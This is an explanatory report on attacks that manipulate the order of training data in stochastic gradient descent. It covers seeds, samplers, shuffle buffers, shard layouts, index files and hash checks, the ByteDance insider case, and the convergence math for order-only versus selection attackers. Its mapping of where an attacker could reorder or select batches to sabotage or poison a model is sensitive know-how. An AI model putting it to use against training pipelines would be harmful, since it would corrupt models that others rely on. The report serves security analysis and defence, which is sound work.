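# Attacks on the random sampling of training data in stochastic gradient descent

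## How stochastic gradient descent draws its data, and what is assumed

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which trains almost all neural networks, adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps, each computed from a small sample of the training data. The mathematics behind the method assumes that each sample is drawn at random. In practice a program draws the samples, usually by shuffling a list with a random number generator, and few training systems check the result. Someone who could predict or control the order of the data might therefore do harm without changing any training examples, a possibility that Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues raised in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021).

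### One step of training

A model's parameters are a long list of numbers, written $\theta$. For each training example $i$ the loss $L_i(\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on that example, and training looks for parameters that make the average loss over all $N$ examples small:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_i(\theta)$$

The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ gives the slope of this average with respect to every parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step the opposite way lowers the loss. Computing the full gradient takes a pass through the whole training set, which is far too much work for one step. SGD makes do with a batch $B_t$ of $b$ examples:

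$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i\in B_t}\nabla L_i(\theta_t)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. An epoch is one pass through the training set, or $N/b$ steps.

As a toy example, suppose the training set is the six numbers 1 to 6, and the model has a single parameter $\theta$, its guess at all of them, with loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta-i)^2$ on the number $i$. The gradient for one example is $\theta-i$ and the full gradient is $\theta-3.5$, so the best guess is 3.5. From $\theta=0$ with a learning rate of 0.1, a step on the full gradient moves the guess to 0.35, while a step on the batch {5, 6} moves it to 0.55 and a step on {1, 2} moves it to 0.15. A single batch can give a step far from the full-gradient step, so the justification for SGD depends on how batches behave on average.

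### Uniformity and independence

Suppose that each of the $b$ places in a batch is equally likely to hold any of the $N$ examples, and write $i_j$ for the example in place $j$. Then for any fixed $\theta$

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{b}\sum_{j=1}^{b}\nabla L_{i_j}(\theta)\right] = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{j=1}^{b}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{N}\nabla L_i(\theta) = \nabla L(\theta)$$

On average, the batch gradient equals the full gradient. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased.

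The usual assumption is that the draws are i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed"), meaning that each example comes from the same distribution (here, the uniform distribution over the training set) and no draw depends on any other. The identity above uses only the uniformity, because averages add up in the same way whether or not the draws depend on one another.

That makes the identity weaker than it looks. A trainer could pick one of the six numbers at random before training starts and use it at every step. The identity would still hold, because each number had a one-in-six chance of being used at any given step. But if the trainer picked 6, the model would end up guessing 6.

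Independence rules this out because it guarantees that the next batch is a fair sample given everything that has already happened, including the parameters $\theta_t$, which depend on the earlier batches. It also means that the error of a batch average shrinks predictably as the batch grows, and that errors at different steps are uncorrelated. An attacker can destroy independence while keeping every example's count correct, and a check that only counts examples would not detect the attack.

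### Four ways to draw from six examples

The table shows several ways to fill batches, each over two epochs of the toy set with a batch size of two (on average, for Poisson subsampling).

| Scheme | First epoch | Second epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling with replacement | {4, 1} {4, 6} {2, 5} | {3, 3} {1, 5} {2, 6} |
| Random reshuffling | {3, 6} {1, 4} {5, 2} | {2, 1} {6, 5} {4, 3} |
| Shuffling once | {3, 6} {1, 4} {5, 2} | {3, 6} {1, 4} {5, 2} |
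| Poisson subsampling | {2, 5, 6} { } {1} | {3, 4} {1, 3, 5, 6} {2} |

Sampling with replacement is the textbook i.i.d. scheme. Each draw is independent of the others, so repeats and omissions are normal. In six draws from a set of six examples, any given example has a 33% chance of never being drawn, and the chance of drawing all six exactly once is about 1.5%.

Random reshuffling puts the data in a new random order each epoch and uses every example once per epoch. Shuffling once picks a random order for the first epoch and keeps it for the rest of training. Poisson subsampling includes each example in each batch independently with a fixed probability, so batch sizes vary. In the toy case, this probability is one third and about 9% of batches are empty. Poisson subsampling is mainly used in DP-SGD, a form of SGD whose privacy guarantee depends on how the batches are drawn.

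Reshuffling draws examples uniformly but not independently. Before an epoch starts, every position in the list is equally likely to hold any example, but an example that has been used can't be drawn again during that epoch. After the batches {1, 2} and {3, 4}, the last batch must be {5, 6}, which has a gradient of $\theta-5.5$, while the full gradient is $\theta-3.5$. Mishchenko, Khaled and Richtárik (2020), in *Random Reshuffling*, state formally that, given the current parameters, the expected gradient of a step inside an epoch differs from the full gradient.

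Reshuffling is nevertheless standard in deep learning, as Mishchenko and colleagues note, and the random sampler in PyTorch, a widely used training library, draws without replacement by default, according to PyTorch's *torch.utils.data* documentation. Almost every training run therefore violates the i.i.d. assumption, usually without harm, because the errors within an epoch offset one another. If one batch contains too many examples of some kind, fewer of them remain for the later batches in that epoch.

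Early guarantees for reshuffling required learning rates on the order of $1/(NS)$, where $S$ limits how quickly the gradients change. Hardly anyone would use rates that small. Liu (2026), in *Random Reshuffling for Smooth Convex Optimization*, proved that on smooth convex problems (roughly, bowl-shaped losses without sharp corners) the worst-case error bound for reshuffling is never worse, up to constant factors, than the one for sampling with replacement. This holds after any number of epochs and at any reasonable learning rate $\eta$. Both bounds contain a noise term proportional to $\eta\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ measures how much the individual gradients disagree at the best parameters. The reshuffling bound multiplies that term by the smaller of 1 and $\eta N S$, which is well below 1 when the learning rate is small.

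Neural network losses aren't convex, so the theorem doesn't cover them directly. A more important limit for attacks is that the guarantee is an average over all possible orders, each equally likely, so it doesn't apply to a particular order that someone has picked.

### Seeds

Computers usually shuffle data with a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that computes a long, random-looking sequence from a starting number called the seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so researchers can repeat a run exactly and an auditor can recompute the data order afterwards. But anyone who has the seed and the code can also work out which position in the data file goes into which batch and, with a copy of the file, which example that is. Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026) point out in *One RNG to Rule Them All* that a known seed also reveals the model's initial weights.

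Some seeds are easy to guess. Prabhu and colleagues found that the Keras library sets its default seed to the fixed string "global_seed", while its TensorFlow version draws one from a billion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. In security work the remedy is a cryptographically secure generator with a secret seed, whose output no feasible computation can tell from true randomness. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) complains that machine-learning tools generally use generators chosen for speed instead. The documentation of Python's *random* module warns against using its generator for security purposes. It also notes that the generator can't produce every possible order of a list of more than 2,080 items. Any serious training set is longer than that, so a shuffle with this generator isn't strictly uniform either. There is no obvious reason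 why the missing orders would be better or worse for training than the others, so this looks like another harmless departure.

### A ladder of attacker powers

"Control of the data order" can mean quite different things. From weakest to strongest:

1. **Predicting the order.** The attacker knows, or can work out, which examples will go into which batch, and can't change it. Even an unpublished order may leak. Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Fun-tuning*, showed that a customer of Google's Gemini fine-tuning service could approximately recover the order in which the service had shuffled the customer's examples. Google has since restricted the settings involved.
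2. **Choosing the seed.** The attacker can try many seeds and keep the one whose result suits them. The order still comes out of the ordinary shuffle, so nothing about it looks wrong.
3. **Permuting the data.** The attacker puts the examples in any order they like but can't alter, add, drop or repeat any. This is the order-only attacker.
4. **Selecting examples.** The attacker decides which genuine examples enter each batch, with repeats and omissions. This is the selection attacker.
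5. **Altering the data.** The attacker changes examples or labels, or adds new ones. This is ordinary data poisoning, which needs no help from the sampling.

In the toy set, an attacker who can only reorder three finished batches has 6 sequences to choose from. One who can also move numbers between the batches has 90, and a selection attacker has 9,261. Reordering the batches is enough to change the result, even though each number still appears exactly once. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a starting guess of zero, the batches {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} in that order leave the guess at 3.81 after one epoch, while the reverse order leaves it at 2.31.

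The ladder isn't perfectly nested. If one seed governs the whole run, choosing it also sets the model's initial weights, which an attacker who controls only the data order can't change. The ladder still separates powers that broader classifications group together. In a talk on the taxonomy of attacks published by NIST, the US standards institute, Vassilev listed the attacker's possible capabilities as control over the training set, the model or the source code, and query access to the model, with no separate entry for control over the order in which intact data arrive.

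### When a departure is exploitable

In this report, a departure from i.i.d. sampling is exploitable if an attacker with less than full control of the data or the code can use it to gain an effect larger than the ordinary variation between seeds. The limit on control excludes attackers who can rewrite the training program, because they can wreck the model directly without manipulating the shuffle. The effect must exceed the variation between seeds because different data orders normally give slightly different models, and damage that an unlucky seed could easily have done is hardly an attack. For a hidden behaviour such as a backdoor, the baseline is how often normally trained models respond to the same trigger.

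Some departures matter even though they don't pass this test. A privacy proof that assumes Poisson subsampling doesn't cover a run that used a shuffle, even if no attacker is involved and accuracy stays the same. This broken guarantee differs from both a harmless departure, such as reshuffling, and a departure an attacker can steer.

Ordinary variation between training runs has been measured quite precisely for small image classifiers. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, changing only the seed. After 64 epochs, the average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points and a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst runs. Most of this variation was chance performance on the particular test pictures. Jordan estimated that the variance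 in true accuracy, on unlimited new pictures, was about 20 times smaller. An attack that lowers the accuracy of a well-trained classifier of this kind by several points therefore changes it far more than changing the seed alone would. Accuracy varies much more when training is short, with a gap of 6.6 points between the best and worst runs after only 4 epochs.

Language models are too expensive to train thousands of times, so estimates of the variation between runs are rougher. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports five runs for each source of randomness in a model with 300 million parameters. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0072 when only the data order changed, 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, and 0.0082 when both did. Changing the order alone thus produces nearly as much spread as changing both. Benchmark scores can vary considerably. *ReScraper* (2026)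 reports an average score of 0.154 over five seeds of a 400-million-parameter model, with a standard deviation of 0.0039, about 2.5% of the average. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a fine-tuning study, the variation between runs was roughly twice the 3.4-point margin of error implied by a test of 1,000 questions. An attack on such a model would be hard to tell from chance unless its effect was large or the training was repeated many times.

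Published figures for seed variation also need careful reading, because changing the seed doesn't always change the data order. The three-seed comparisons in *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) turned out to vary the initial weights but not the data order, because the seed was never passed to the shuffle.

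## How training pipelines set the order, and who could change it

A training example passes through several programs, often run by different organisations, between the disk that stores it and the chip that computes its gradient. Almost any of these programs can influence which batch the example ends up in. The route is so long because some datasets are very large. The English part of FineWeb, a public collection of web text, takes up 45 terabytes, according to Hugging Face's *Stream*, a guide to the company's data-loading library. Few machines can hold that much, so a training program has to read it piece by piece over a network and can't shuffle the whole collection in memory.

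### From storage to the chip

Suppose a training example is one web page from such a collection. It starts in an object store, a service that stores named files and sends them on request. Large datasets may also sit on a content distribution network, which keeps copies of the files on servers in many places. Whoever prepared the dataset packed the examples into larger files, usually called shards. TensorFlow's *TFDS and determinism* describes the same arrangement for that library's big datasets. Reading a shard from start to end is much faster than jumping between random positions in remote storage, so most large pipelines fetch whole shards.

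The training machines download the shards and may keep copies in a local cache, which can make the order less random. In tf.data, the data-loading part of the TensorFlow library, a cache replays the same elements on every pass, so TensorFlow's documentation advises shuffling after the cache. A program that shuffles before caching uses the same order throughout training. If the cache is a file, it also persists between runs, and changes to the earlier steps have no effect until someone deletes the file. A programmer who fixes a faulty shuffle that comes before the cache could therefore keep training with the faulty order.

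Next, a sampler sets the order of the examples. If the program can look up any example by number, the sampler only shuffles a list of these numbers, called indices. In PyTorch, the main process draws the indices and sends them to worker processes, which fetch the examples. Each worker loads two batches in advance by default, so eight workers can have 16 batches waiting. If the data arrive as a stream, there is no list to shuffle, so the program mixes the examples in a small waiting area called a shuffle buffer. Finally, the program stacks the chosen examples into a batch and passes it to the accelerator, the chip that does the training arithmetic.

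| Stage | Who usually controls it | Randomness it adds | What checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object store or distribution network | A cloud or network provider | None | File hashes, if the trainer compares them |
| Shards | Whoever prepared the dataset | None, unless they shuffled before writing | The same hashes |
| Cache | The operator of the training cluster | None | Usually nothing after the download |
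| Index sampler | The authors of the training code and its libraries | A shuffle of the whole list or of large blocks | At most, the length of the list |
| Shuffle buffer | The same authors | A local shuffle | Usually nothing |
| Prefetching workers | The same authors and the machine's operator | None | By default, PyTorch returns batches in the order requested |
| Batch | The training code | None | The shapes of the arrays |

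Most of the randomness comes from two of these stages, and every later stage has to preserve the order. Shumailov and colleagues list five places where an attacker could put code that changes the order: the operating system that handles file requests, the disk, the sampling software, the manager of distributed storage, and the prefetching step. At the prefetching step, for example, an attacker could rearrange the 16 waiting batches without making any unusual requests to the sampler.

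### What a sampler will accept

PyTorch's only stated requirement for a sampler is that it yield indices one after another and have a length. A sampler may repeat some examples and leave out others, as PyTorch's built-in weighted sampler does when it draws examples according to weights the user sets. This can be used to show rare classes more often. The documentation also shows how to write a sampler that sorts texts by length, which puts texts of similar length together. Because these are ordinary uses, an order that isn't random or that omits examples doesn't prove an attack, and a library can't simply refuse it.

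PyTorch's DistributedSampler divides the data between processes that train one model together. Every process shuffles the full list of indices with the same seed and then takes every $n$-th index, where $n$ is the number of processes. If the shuffled toy set is 3, 6, 1, 4, 5, 2 and there are two processes, the first trains on 3, 1 and 5 and the second on 6, 4 and 2. If the list doesn't divide evenly, the sampler repeats a few examples by default, but the user can set it to drop a few instead.

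The scheme works only if all the processes use the same seed. If two processes used different seeds by mistake, each would take its own random half of the data, so about a quarter of the examples would go unused in that epoch and another quarter would appear twice. PyTorch's final check, that each process's list has the right length, would not catch the mistake.

Some training programs also save the order to disk. Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's open code for training large language models, computes a shuffled index before training and writes it to an array file, which the processes in a run can load instead of recomputing it. Someone with write access to that file could therefore reorder the data without changing the examples or the code.

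### Why a buffer shuffles only locally

The program fills a shuffle buffer of size $k$ with the first $k$ examples in the stream. It then picks one at random, sends it to training, replaces it with the next one from the stream, and repeats. According to TensorFlow's *shuffle and repeat*, a perfect shuffle needs a buffer as large as the dataset.

If the buffer is smaller than the dataset, the output order still depends partly on the stored order. With a buffer of $k$ examples, the first $t$ examples output must come from the first $k+t-1$ in the stream, because the program hasn't read any others yet. For example, if the numbers 1 to 6 are stored in order and the buffer and batches each hold two, the first batch is {1, 2} half the time, and {1, 3} or {2, 3} a quarter of the time each. The mean of the first batch is 1.875 on average, compared with 3.5 for the whole set. This buffer can produce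 only 32 of the 720 possible orders of the six numbers.

The buffer departs more seriously from independent, uniform sampling than ordinary reshuffling does. Reshuffling gives up independence but keeps each draw uniform. The buffer also loses uniformity, so the first step's gradient estimate is biased.

The buffer limits how early an example can come out but not how late. An example in a full buffer leaves at each draw with probability $1/k$, so it stays for $k$ draws on average, and a few examples stay much longer. With a buffer of 1,000, about 0.7% of examples are still there after 5,000 draws. This spreads the examples out a little but leaves patterns on a much larger scale intact.

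Hugging Face's streaming library uses a buffer of 1,000 by default. Suppose someone stores a million pictures sorted into ten classes of 100,000 each and streams them from a single file with that default. The second class can't appear until nearly 100,000 pictures have gone by, so with batches of 256 the first 386 batches contain only one class. According to the tutorial *How to shuffle in TensorFlow*, the loss then tends to fall very low as the model adapts to one kind of data, jump back to chance level when the kind changes, and fall again.

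Small buffers are common because large ones take memory and time to fill. *Best Practices*, a guide by the chip company Cerebras for an older TensorFlow release, gives ten times the batch size as a practical value, so an example typically waits only about ten steps in the buffer. WebDataset, a library for streaming training data from archive files, also has a shuffle buffer, according to the documentation of scDataset, a similar tool.

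The usual remedy is to shuffle twice, first the order of the shards and then the examples within a buffer or block. Hugging Face's library does this whenever the data come in several files. The first shuffle helps more when there are more files. One dataset in the guide, a collection of Amazon reviews, has four files, which allow only 24 orders. The library can divide the same data into 3,600 pieces, and shuffling those pieces then provides most of the randomness.

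MosaicML Streaming, a library for training across many machines, uses a more elaborate shuffle. According to MosaicML's *Shuffling*, the library shuffles the order of the shards, deals them into buckets, normally one per machine, and then shuffles the examples within each bucket. The default method spreads the examples of each shard over a range of up to 4 million positions when there is one bucket, and up to 262,144 when there are many. This makes the shuffle quality slightly lower but downloads steadier, according to MosaicML's *Source code for streaming.base.shuffle.py1e*. The library can also shuffle all the examples together, but the documentation warns that this often makes training much slower.

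Some of the unevenness lasts throughout training. According to a comment in MosaicML's *Source code for streaming.base.shuffle*, each machine keeps the same shards in every epoch and changes only the order in which it reads them. TensorFlow's advice on loading datasets describes the same behaviour for workers that read separate files. Two examples in different machines' shards can still contribute to the same update, since the machines combine their gradients, but no machine processes both.

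An attacker can therefore use the layout of the files to influence the training order. MosaicML recommends its lightest methods, which shuffle only within a shard, for datasets that someone has already shuffled, so the trainer relies on that person to have done this properly. Even with a better method, whoever writes the shards decides which examples to group together. They can't place an example in a particular batch, but they can make a stretch of training unusually rich in one kind of data, and every file will look normal on inspection.

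### What file hashes protect

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from the contents of a file. With a secure hash function, nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same fingerprint. A trainer with a trusted list of hashes can therefore detect whether a storage provider has altered a shard. This includes changes to the order of examples within the shard, because swapping two examples changes the file's bytes.

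It contains no information about when the training program reads the shard, or what the program reads before and after it. The publisher of a dataset couldn't add that information in advance, because every run is supposed to use a different order.

Hashes still greatly limit what a provider can do. If the program asks for shard 17 by name and checks the result against the hash for shard 17, the provider can't substitute shard 40. It can only send the right file, send it late or send nothing. By default, PyTorch waits for a late batch, so a delay slows training but doesn't change the order. PyTorch also has an option to return batches as they become ready, which, according to its documentation, can skew the data the model receives when the dataset is unbalanced. With that option on, a provider that controls only timing gains some influence over the order. If the program skips files it fails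 to fetch, the provider can also drop examples, which is a crude form of the selection attacker's power.

The check also doesn't cover reads made after the download. A program normally verifies a file once and then reads from the local copy throughout training. When the program requests one example, malicious code in the operating system could return another genuine example from the same file. If an auditor later read the file from start to end to recompute the hash, the same code could return the correct bytes.

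### Accidents

Data orders sometimes go wrong without an attacker, and these accidents give some idea of how closely people watch the order. The most direct measurement comes from *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024), which searched public code on GitHub for programs that group examples into batches and then shuffle the batches. The search found 290 files that do this (2.6% of the total) and about 10,800 that shuffle the examples first.

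In the toy set, batching first means that 1 always shares a batch with 2, 3 with 4 and 5 with 6. The shuffle can produce only 6 sequences of batches instead of 90. If the stored data are already in random order, the grouping is fixed but random, which probably does little damage. If they are sorted by class, each batch may contain a single class throughout training. Whoever arranges the file also decides exactly what goes into each batch. In private training, the mistake also weakens the privacy protection.

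The count is rough. The search matched only two commands written one directly after the other in TensorFlow's style, so it missed programs that put them on separate lines. It also counted files, not training runs. Some of the 290 may be exercises or copies of one another, and some may use data in a harmless order. The figure is good evidence that the mistake is easy to make and remains in published code, but it doesn't show what share of serious models have it.

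DistributedSampler shuffles with a seed plus the current epoch number, which the program has to supply by calling a function named set_epoch. If the programmer leaves the call out, training runs without an error but uses the same order in every epoch. This is the scheme called shuffling once, and it is a fairly mild fault because that single order is still random. A user on PyTorch's forum asked *Why is 'sampler.set_epoch(epoch)' needed for DistributedSampler?* after noticing that some example programs make the call and others skip it. Hugging Face's library has a function with the same name and purpose.

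Another bug can make all the worker processes produce identical "random" numbers, because on many systems each worker starts as a copy of the main process, including the state of its random number generators. PyTorch seeds its own generator differently in each worker, but according to its documentation, the seeds of other libraries may be duplicated. In older versions this happened with NumPy, the standard numerical library for Python, which many programs use to crop or flip pictures at random. The bug usually doesn't affect the order of the examples, because the main process draws the indices, but it reduces variety because several workers apply the same crops and flips to different pictures.

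Streaming can also duplicate data. Each worker receives its own copy of the dataset object and reads the whole stream unless the user's code divides it among the workers. In PyTorch's example, two workers reading the numbers 3 to 6 return 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6. MosaicML's library leaves shuffling off by default.

These faults matter for security because none of them stops the program, and most leave a model that still learns something. An attacker whose change looked like a forgotten set_epoch call could plausibly claim it was a mistake, although such a mild change to the order would do the attacker little good.

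### Generators, seeds and tests

Even a correct shuffle is only as unpredictable as the random number generator behind it. Prabhu and colleagues, who found the guessable Keras seeds, examined 13 frameworks and libraries, whose practices vary widely. PyTorch uses the Mersenne Twister generator on CPUs and Philox on GPUs. It normally takes its seed from randomness collected by the operating system, but on 32-bit Windows it uses the system time. JAX, a Google framework, has no default seed, so users must supply their own. NumPy generates its default seeds securely but uses them in generators that aren't secure. Scikit-learn takes all its randomness from NumPy.

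A good seed doesn't fully make up for a weak generator. Someone who sees enough of the Mersenne Twister's raw output can work out its internal state and predict the rest. Only two of the 13 systems, the privacy libraries Opacus and Diffprivlib, offer a cryptographically secure generator, and in Opacus the user has to switch it on. The add-on that Opacus needs for this had not been updated since 2021 and didn't work with current versions without extra effort.

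Seeds taken from a clock are weak because an attacker can often guess roughly when a program started. Prabhu and colleagues found that TensorFlow Federated, a library for training across many users' devices, seeded some of its privacy noise from the server's clock. An attacker who knows the start time to within ten seconds has about ten million microsecond values to try, which takes a computer little time. A shuffle with a clock-based seed would have the same weakness.

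Data-loading tools also have default seeds. DistributedSampler uses seed 0 unless the user changes it, and MosaicML's library derives all of its randomness from the seed 9176. If a run keeps the default seed, someone who contributed a document and knows the dataset's layout and the run's other settings could work out when the model will train on it, without having to guess the seed.

The frameworks test their random number generators, mostly by confirming that the same seed gives the same numbers and that the numbers fall within the expected range. They rarely include statistical tests of whether the numbers follow the right distribution. TensorFlow has them for two distributions, and only when used with Keras. JAX Privacy has one for the bell-shaped noise it adds. PyTorch has one for a module that its machine-learning functions don't use. None of these tests covers the random permutation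 behind a shuffle. Developers run these tests on the library, so even a thorough set would not reveal that someone had replaced the shuffle on a particular machine. Prabhu and colleagues built RNGGuard, a tool that checks randomness during a run.

### The ByteDance case

The best-known allegation of sabotage inside a training cluster involves ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. In October 2024 it confirmed that it had fired an intern that August for maliciously interfering with a research project's training jobs. The company said the interference hadn't affected its commercial products or its large language models. It also said that online claims of more than 8,000 graphics chips involved and millions of dollars in losses were greatly exaggerated.

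Anonymous posts alleged that the intern had modified the cluster's copy of PyTorch, including its random seeds and data loading, killed other people's jobs, and tampered with saved models. ByteDance's public statement didn't describe the method, so it doesn't confirm that anyone altered a seed or a data loader. In November 2024 Chinese media reported that ByteDance had sued the former intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology.

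ByteDance did confirm that an intern was able to disrupt colleagues' training, apparently for some time. If the rumours were true, the intern could also rewrite shared code, which is far more power than an attacker has who controls only the order of the data. The case is decent evidence that insiders are a threat in general, but very weak evidence that anyone has attacked a real model through the order of its data.

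### Why not change the data instead?

One objection to taking ordering attacks seriously is that anyone who can reorder training examples before they reach the model can probably also change them, which is easier and does more damage.

This seems right for several of the positions that Shumailov and colleagues list. Code in the operating system can alter a label as easily as it can swap two requests, and it can also edit the finished model. The sampler isn't well isolated either. Most training programs are written in Python, where any loaded library can replace functions in other libraries at run time. RNGGuard installs its protections this way, and a malicious sampling library could use the same ability to change the data, the loss or the weights.

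Shumailov and colleagues reply that different parties may control the different components of a large training system. A few positions do give power over the order without giving power over the content:

- A person who can set the seed in a job's configuration but can't edit the code.
- A person who can write to a saved index file but has only read access to the data.
- A storage provider whose files the trainer checks against hashes, when the program uses batches as they arrive.
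- A supplier who packs public data into shards, when others can compare each example with the original.

These arrangements are realistic. They exist because someone protected the data with hashes or permissions but did not protect the order. Where the data has no such protection, the objection still applies.

Reordering is also harder to notice than ordinary poisoning. An investigator who suspects poisoning can search the dataset for strange examples, wrong labels or a repeated trigger. A reordering attack leaves the dataset intact, so all the hashes match. In two of the four variants that Shumailov and colleagues describe, every example also appears exactly once per epoch, so counting how often each one is used would not reveal the attack. An attacker with full access might choose reordering for this reason alone.

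An attack that leaves the data clean can still leave traces elsewhere. Modifying the sampler changes a file, and a log of the indices would record a strange order. Prabhu and colleagues consider tampering with a framework less covert than tampering with its seed or with the smaller libraries it depends on. A chosen seed leaves the fewest traces, since it's just a number in a settings file.

Altering data is the strongest power an attacker can have, but it isn't always the hardest to get. Anyone can publish a web page that a crawler may later collect for training, while few people can change a company's sampler or index files. An outsider who wants to corrupt a language model would therefore probably start with a web page. Ordering attacks make more sense for an insider or supplier who already has access to the pipeline and expects others to inspect the data.

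People with the narrowest access generally also have the least precise control over the order. The shard shuffle and the buffer can disrupt a supplier's arrangement, and someone who can only choose a seed is limited to the orders the generator can produce. Write access to the index file is also narrow, but it allows any order.

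## What happens to convergence when the order is hostile

The harm a hostile order can do depends mainly on the learning rate, the number of epochs, and whether every example is still used equally often.

### One epoch, written out

Suppose an epoch has $m$ batches. Write $g_j$ for the gradient of batch $j$ at the parameters $\theta_1$ where the epoch starts, and $H_j$ for its matrix of second derivatives (its curvature), which describes how that gradient changes as the parameters move. By the time batch $j$ comes up, the earlier batches have already moved the parameters by about $-\eta\sum_{k<j}g_k$. Its gradient is therefore no longer $g_j$ but about $g_j-\eta H_j\sum_{k<j}g_k$. Adding up all the steps gives

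$$\theta_{m+1} = \theta_1 - \eta\sum_{j=1}^{m} g_j + \eta^2\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{k<j} H_j\,g_k + O(m^3\eta^3)$$

The first sum contains every batch once, so it is the same for every order. Moving examples between batches of equal size doesn't change it either. Order starts to matter in the double sum, which has a factor of $\eta^2$ and where batch $k$ influences batch $j$ only if $k$ comes earlier. Shumailov and colleagues use this expansion to explain their attacks, which search for orders that make the double sum counteract the first.

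The toy set of the numbers 1 to 6 can be split into the batches {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}. With a starting guess of zero and a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.1, the guess after one epoch is 0.987 if the batches come in ascending order and 0.911 if they come in descending order. The gap between the two orders is exactly $8\eta^2-4\eta^3$. Cutting the learning rate to 0.01 shrinks the gap from 0.076 to 0.0008, about a hundredfold, while progress over the epoch falls only about tenfold.

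As the learning rate $\eta$ falls, the effect of a hostile order shrinks more slowly over a whole run than over a single epoch, because a lower learning rate needs more epochs to make the same progress. The total displacement is roughly proportional to $\eta$ and grows with the number of steps in an epoch.

The expansion is accurate only when the parameters move little during an epoch. With 50,000 images, batches of 128 and a learning rate of $\eta = 0.1$, an epoch has $m = 391$ steps and $\eta m$ is about 39, so the omitted terms can easily be larger than the ones kept. Here the formula can be used to explain why the order matters, but not to predict how much.

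Shumailov and colleagues also worked out when sorting is sure to help the attacker, for a model with one parameter and losses that always curve upwards. Suppose the gradients follow a bell curve, and the curvature always lies between two positive limits, $c$ and $C$. Using the largest gradients first then increases the expected double sum, and so holds back the epoch's progress, whenever

$$\frac{\text{standard deviation of the gradients}}{\text{mean of the gradients}} \ge \sqrt{\pi}\left(\frac{C}{c}-1\right)$$

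If the largest curvature is twice the smallest, the standard deviation has to be at least 1.8 times the mean. Averaging makes this condition harder to meet, because the gradients of random batches of 100 examples have the same mean as those of single examples but a tenth of the standard deviation. An attacker who can only reorder finished batches therefore has less variation to exploit than one who can sort the examples before they are batched. Shumailov and colleagues give this as the reason their attacks differ in strength.

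### Batches that are wrong on average

Another calculation follows the loss from one step to the next. Let $g_t$ now be the batch gradient at step $t$, and let $S$ again limit how quickly the gradients change. Then

$$L(\theta_{t+1}) \le L(\theta_t) - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)\cdot g_t + \frac{S\eta^2}{2}\|g_t\|^2$$

Write $\beta_t$ for the bias, the average difference between the batch gradient and the full gradient given the current parameters. Averaging the inequality, adding it up over $T$ steps and dividing by $\eta T$ gives

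$$\min_{t}\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla L(\theta_t)\|^2 \le \frac{L(\theta_1)-L^*}{\eta T} + \frac{S\eta}{2}G^2 - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla L(\theta_t)\cdot\beta_t\big]$$

where $L^*$ is the lowest possible loss and $G^2$ is an upper limit on the average squared length of a batch gradient. With fair sampling the bias is zero and the last term disappears. The trainer can then make the other two terms as small as they like, by choosing a low learning rate and training for long enough. But the last term has no factor of $\eta$ in front of it. If the bias points against the true gradient, this term is positive, and lowering the learning rate doesn't remove it.

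Shumailov and colleagues derive this bound in an appendix (with a few misprints) and remark that the last term doesn't depend on the learning rate in any obvious way. That is right for a selection attacker, but under an order-only attacker the term shrinks with the learning rate. Every example still appears once per epoch, so at any fixed parameters the biases of one epoch add up to zero. If the learning rate is low enough that the parameters barely move during the epoch, $\nabla L$ barely changes either, and the products in the last term nearly cancel.

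Sampling errors in the gradient don't cancel out if the attacker keeps repeating some examples and leaving out others. Suppose example $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of the examples used in training. Training then minimises $\sum_i w_i L_i(\theta)$ instead of the plain average of the losses. It may still converge, but to a solution of the weighted problem rather than the original one, and a lower learning rate only brings it closer to that wrong solution.

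This is the main difference between the two attackers. **An order-only attacker slows or displaces training by an amount that small enough steps remove, given enough epochs. A selection attacker changes the objective.**

### A thousand points in two clusters

Both cases can be worked out exactly in a small example. Koloskova, Doikov and colleagues (2023) use a version of it in *On Convergence of Incremental Gradient for Non-Convex Smooth Functions* and credit it to Mohtashami, Stich and Jaggi.

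The training set has 500 points at $a=-1$ followed by 500 points at $a=+1$. The model is a single number $x$ with loss $\frac{1}{2}(x-a)^2$ on each point, so $x=0$ minimizes the average loss. Each step uses one point and moves $x$ a fraction $\eta$ of the way to it, leaving a fraction $r=1-\eta$ of the distance.

Starting an epoch at $x$, the first 500 steps take the model to $-1+(x+1)r^{500}$, and the next 500 pull it towards $+1$ in the same way. After enough epochs it settles into a cycle in which it ends each epoch where it started. Solving for that point gives

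$$x = \frac{1-r^{500}}{1+r^{500}}$$

Halfway through each epoch, the model is the same distance from zero on the other side. If the points alternate between $-1$ and $+1$ instead, the same calculation with 1 in place of 500 gives a distance of $\eta/(2-\eta)$. If the attacker feeds only $+1$, the model goes to 1 at any learning rate.

| Learning rate | Sorted | Alternating | Reshuffled (standard deviation) | Only +1 |
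|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.053 | 0.23 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.987 | 0.0050 | 0.063 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.245 | 0.0005 | 0.0062 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.025 | 0.00005 | 0.0002 | 1 |

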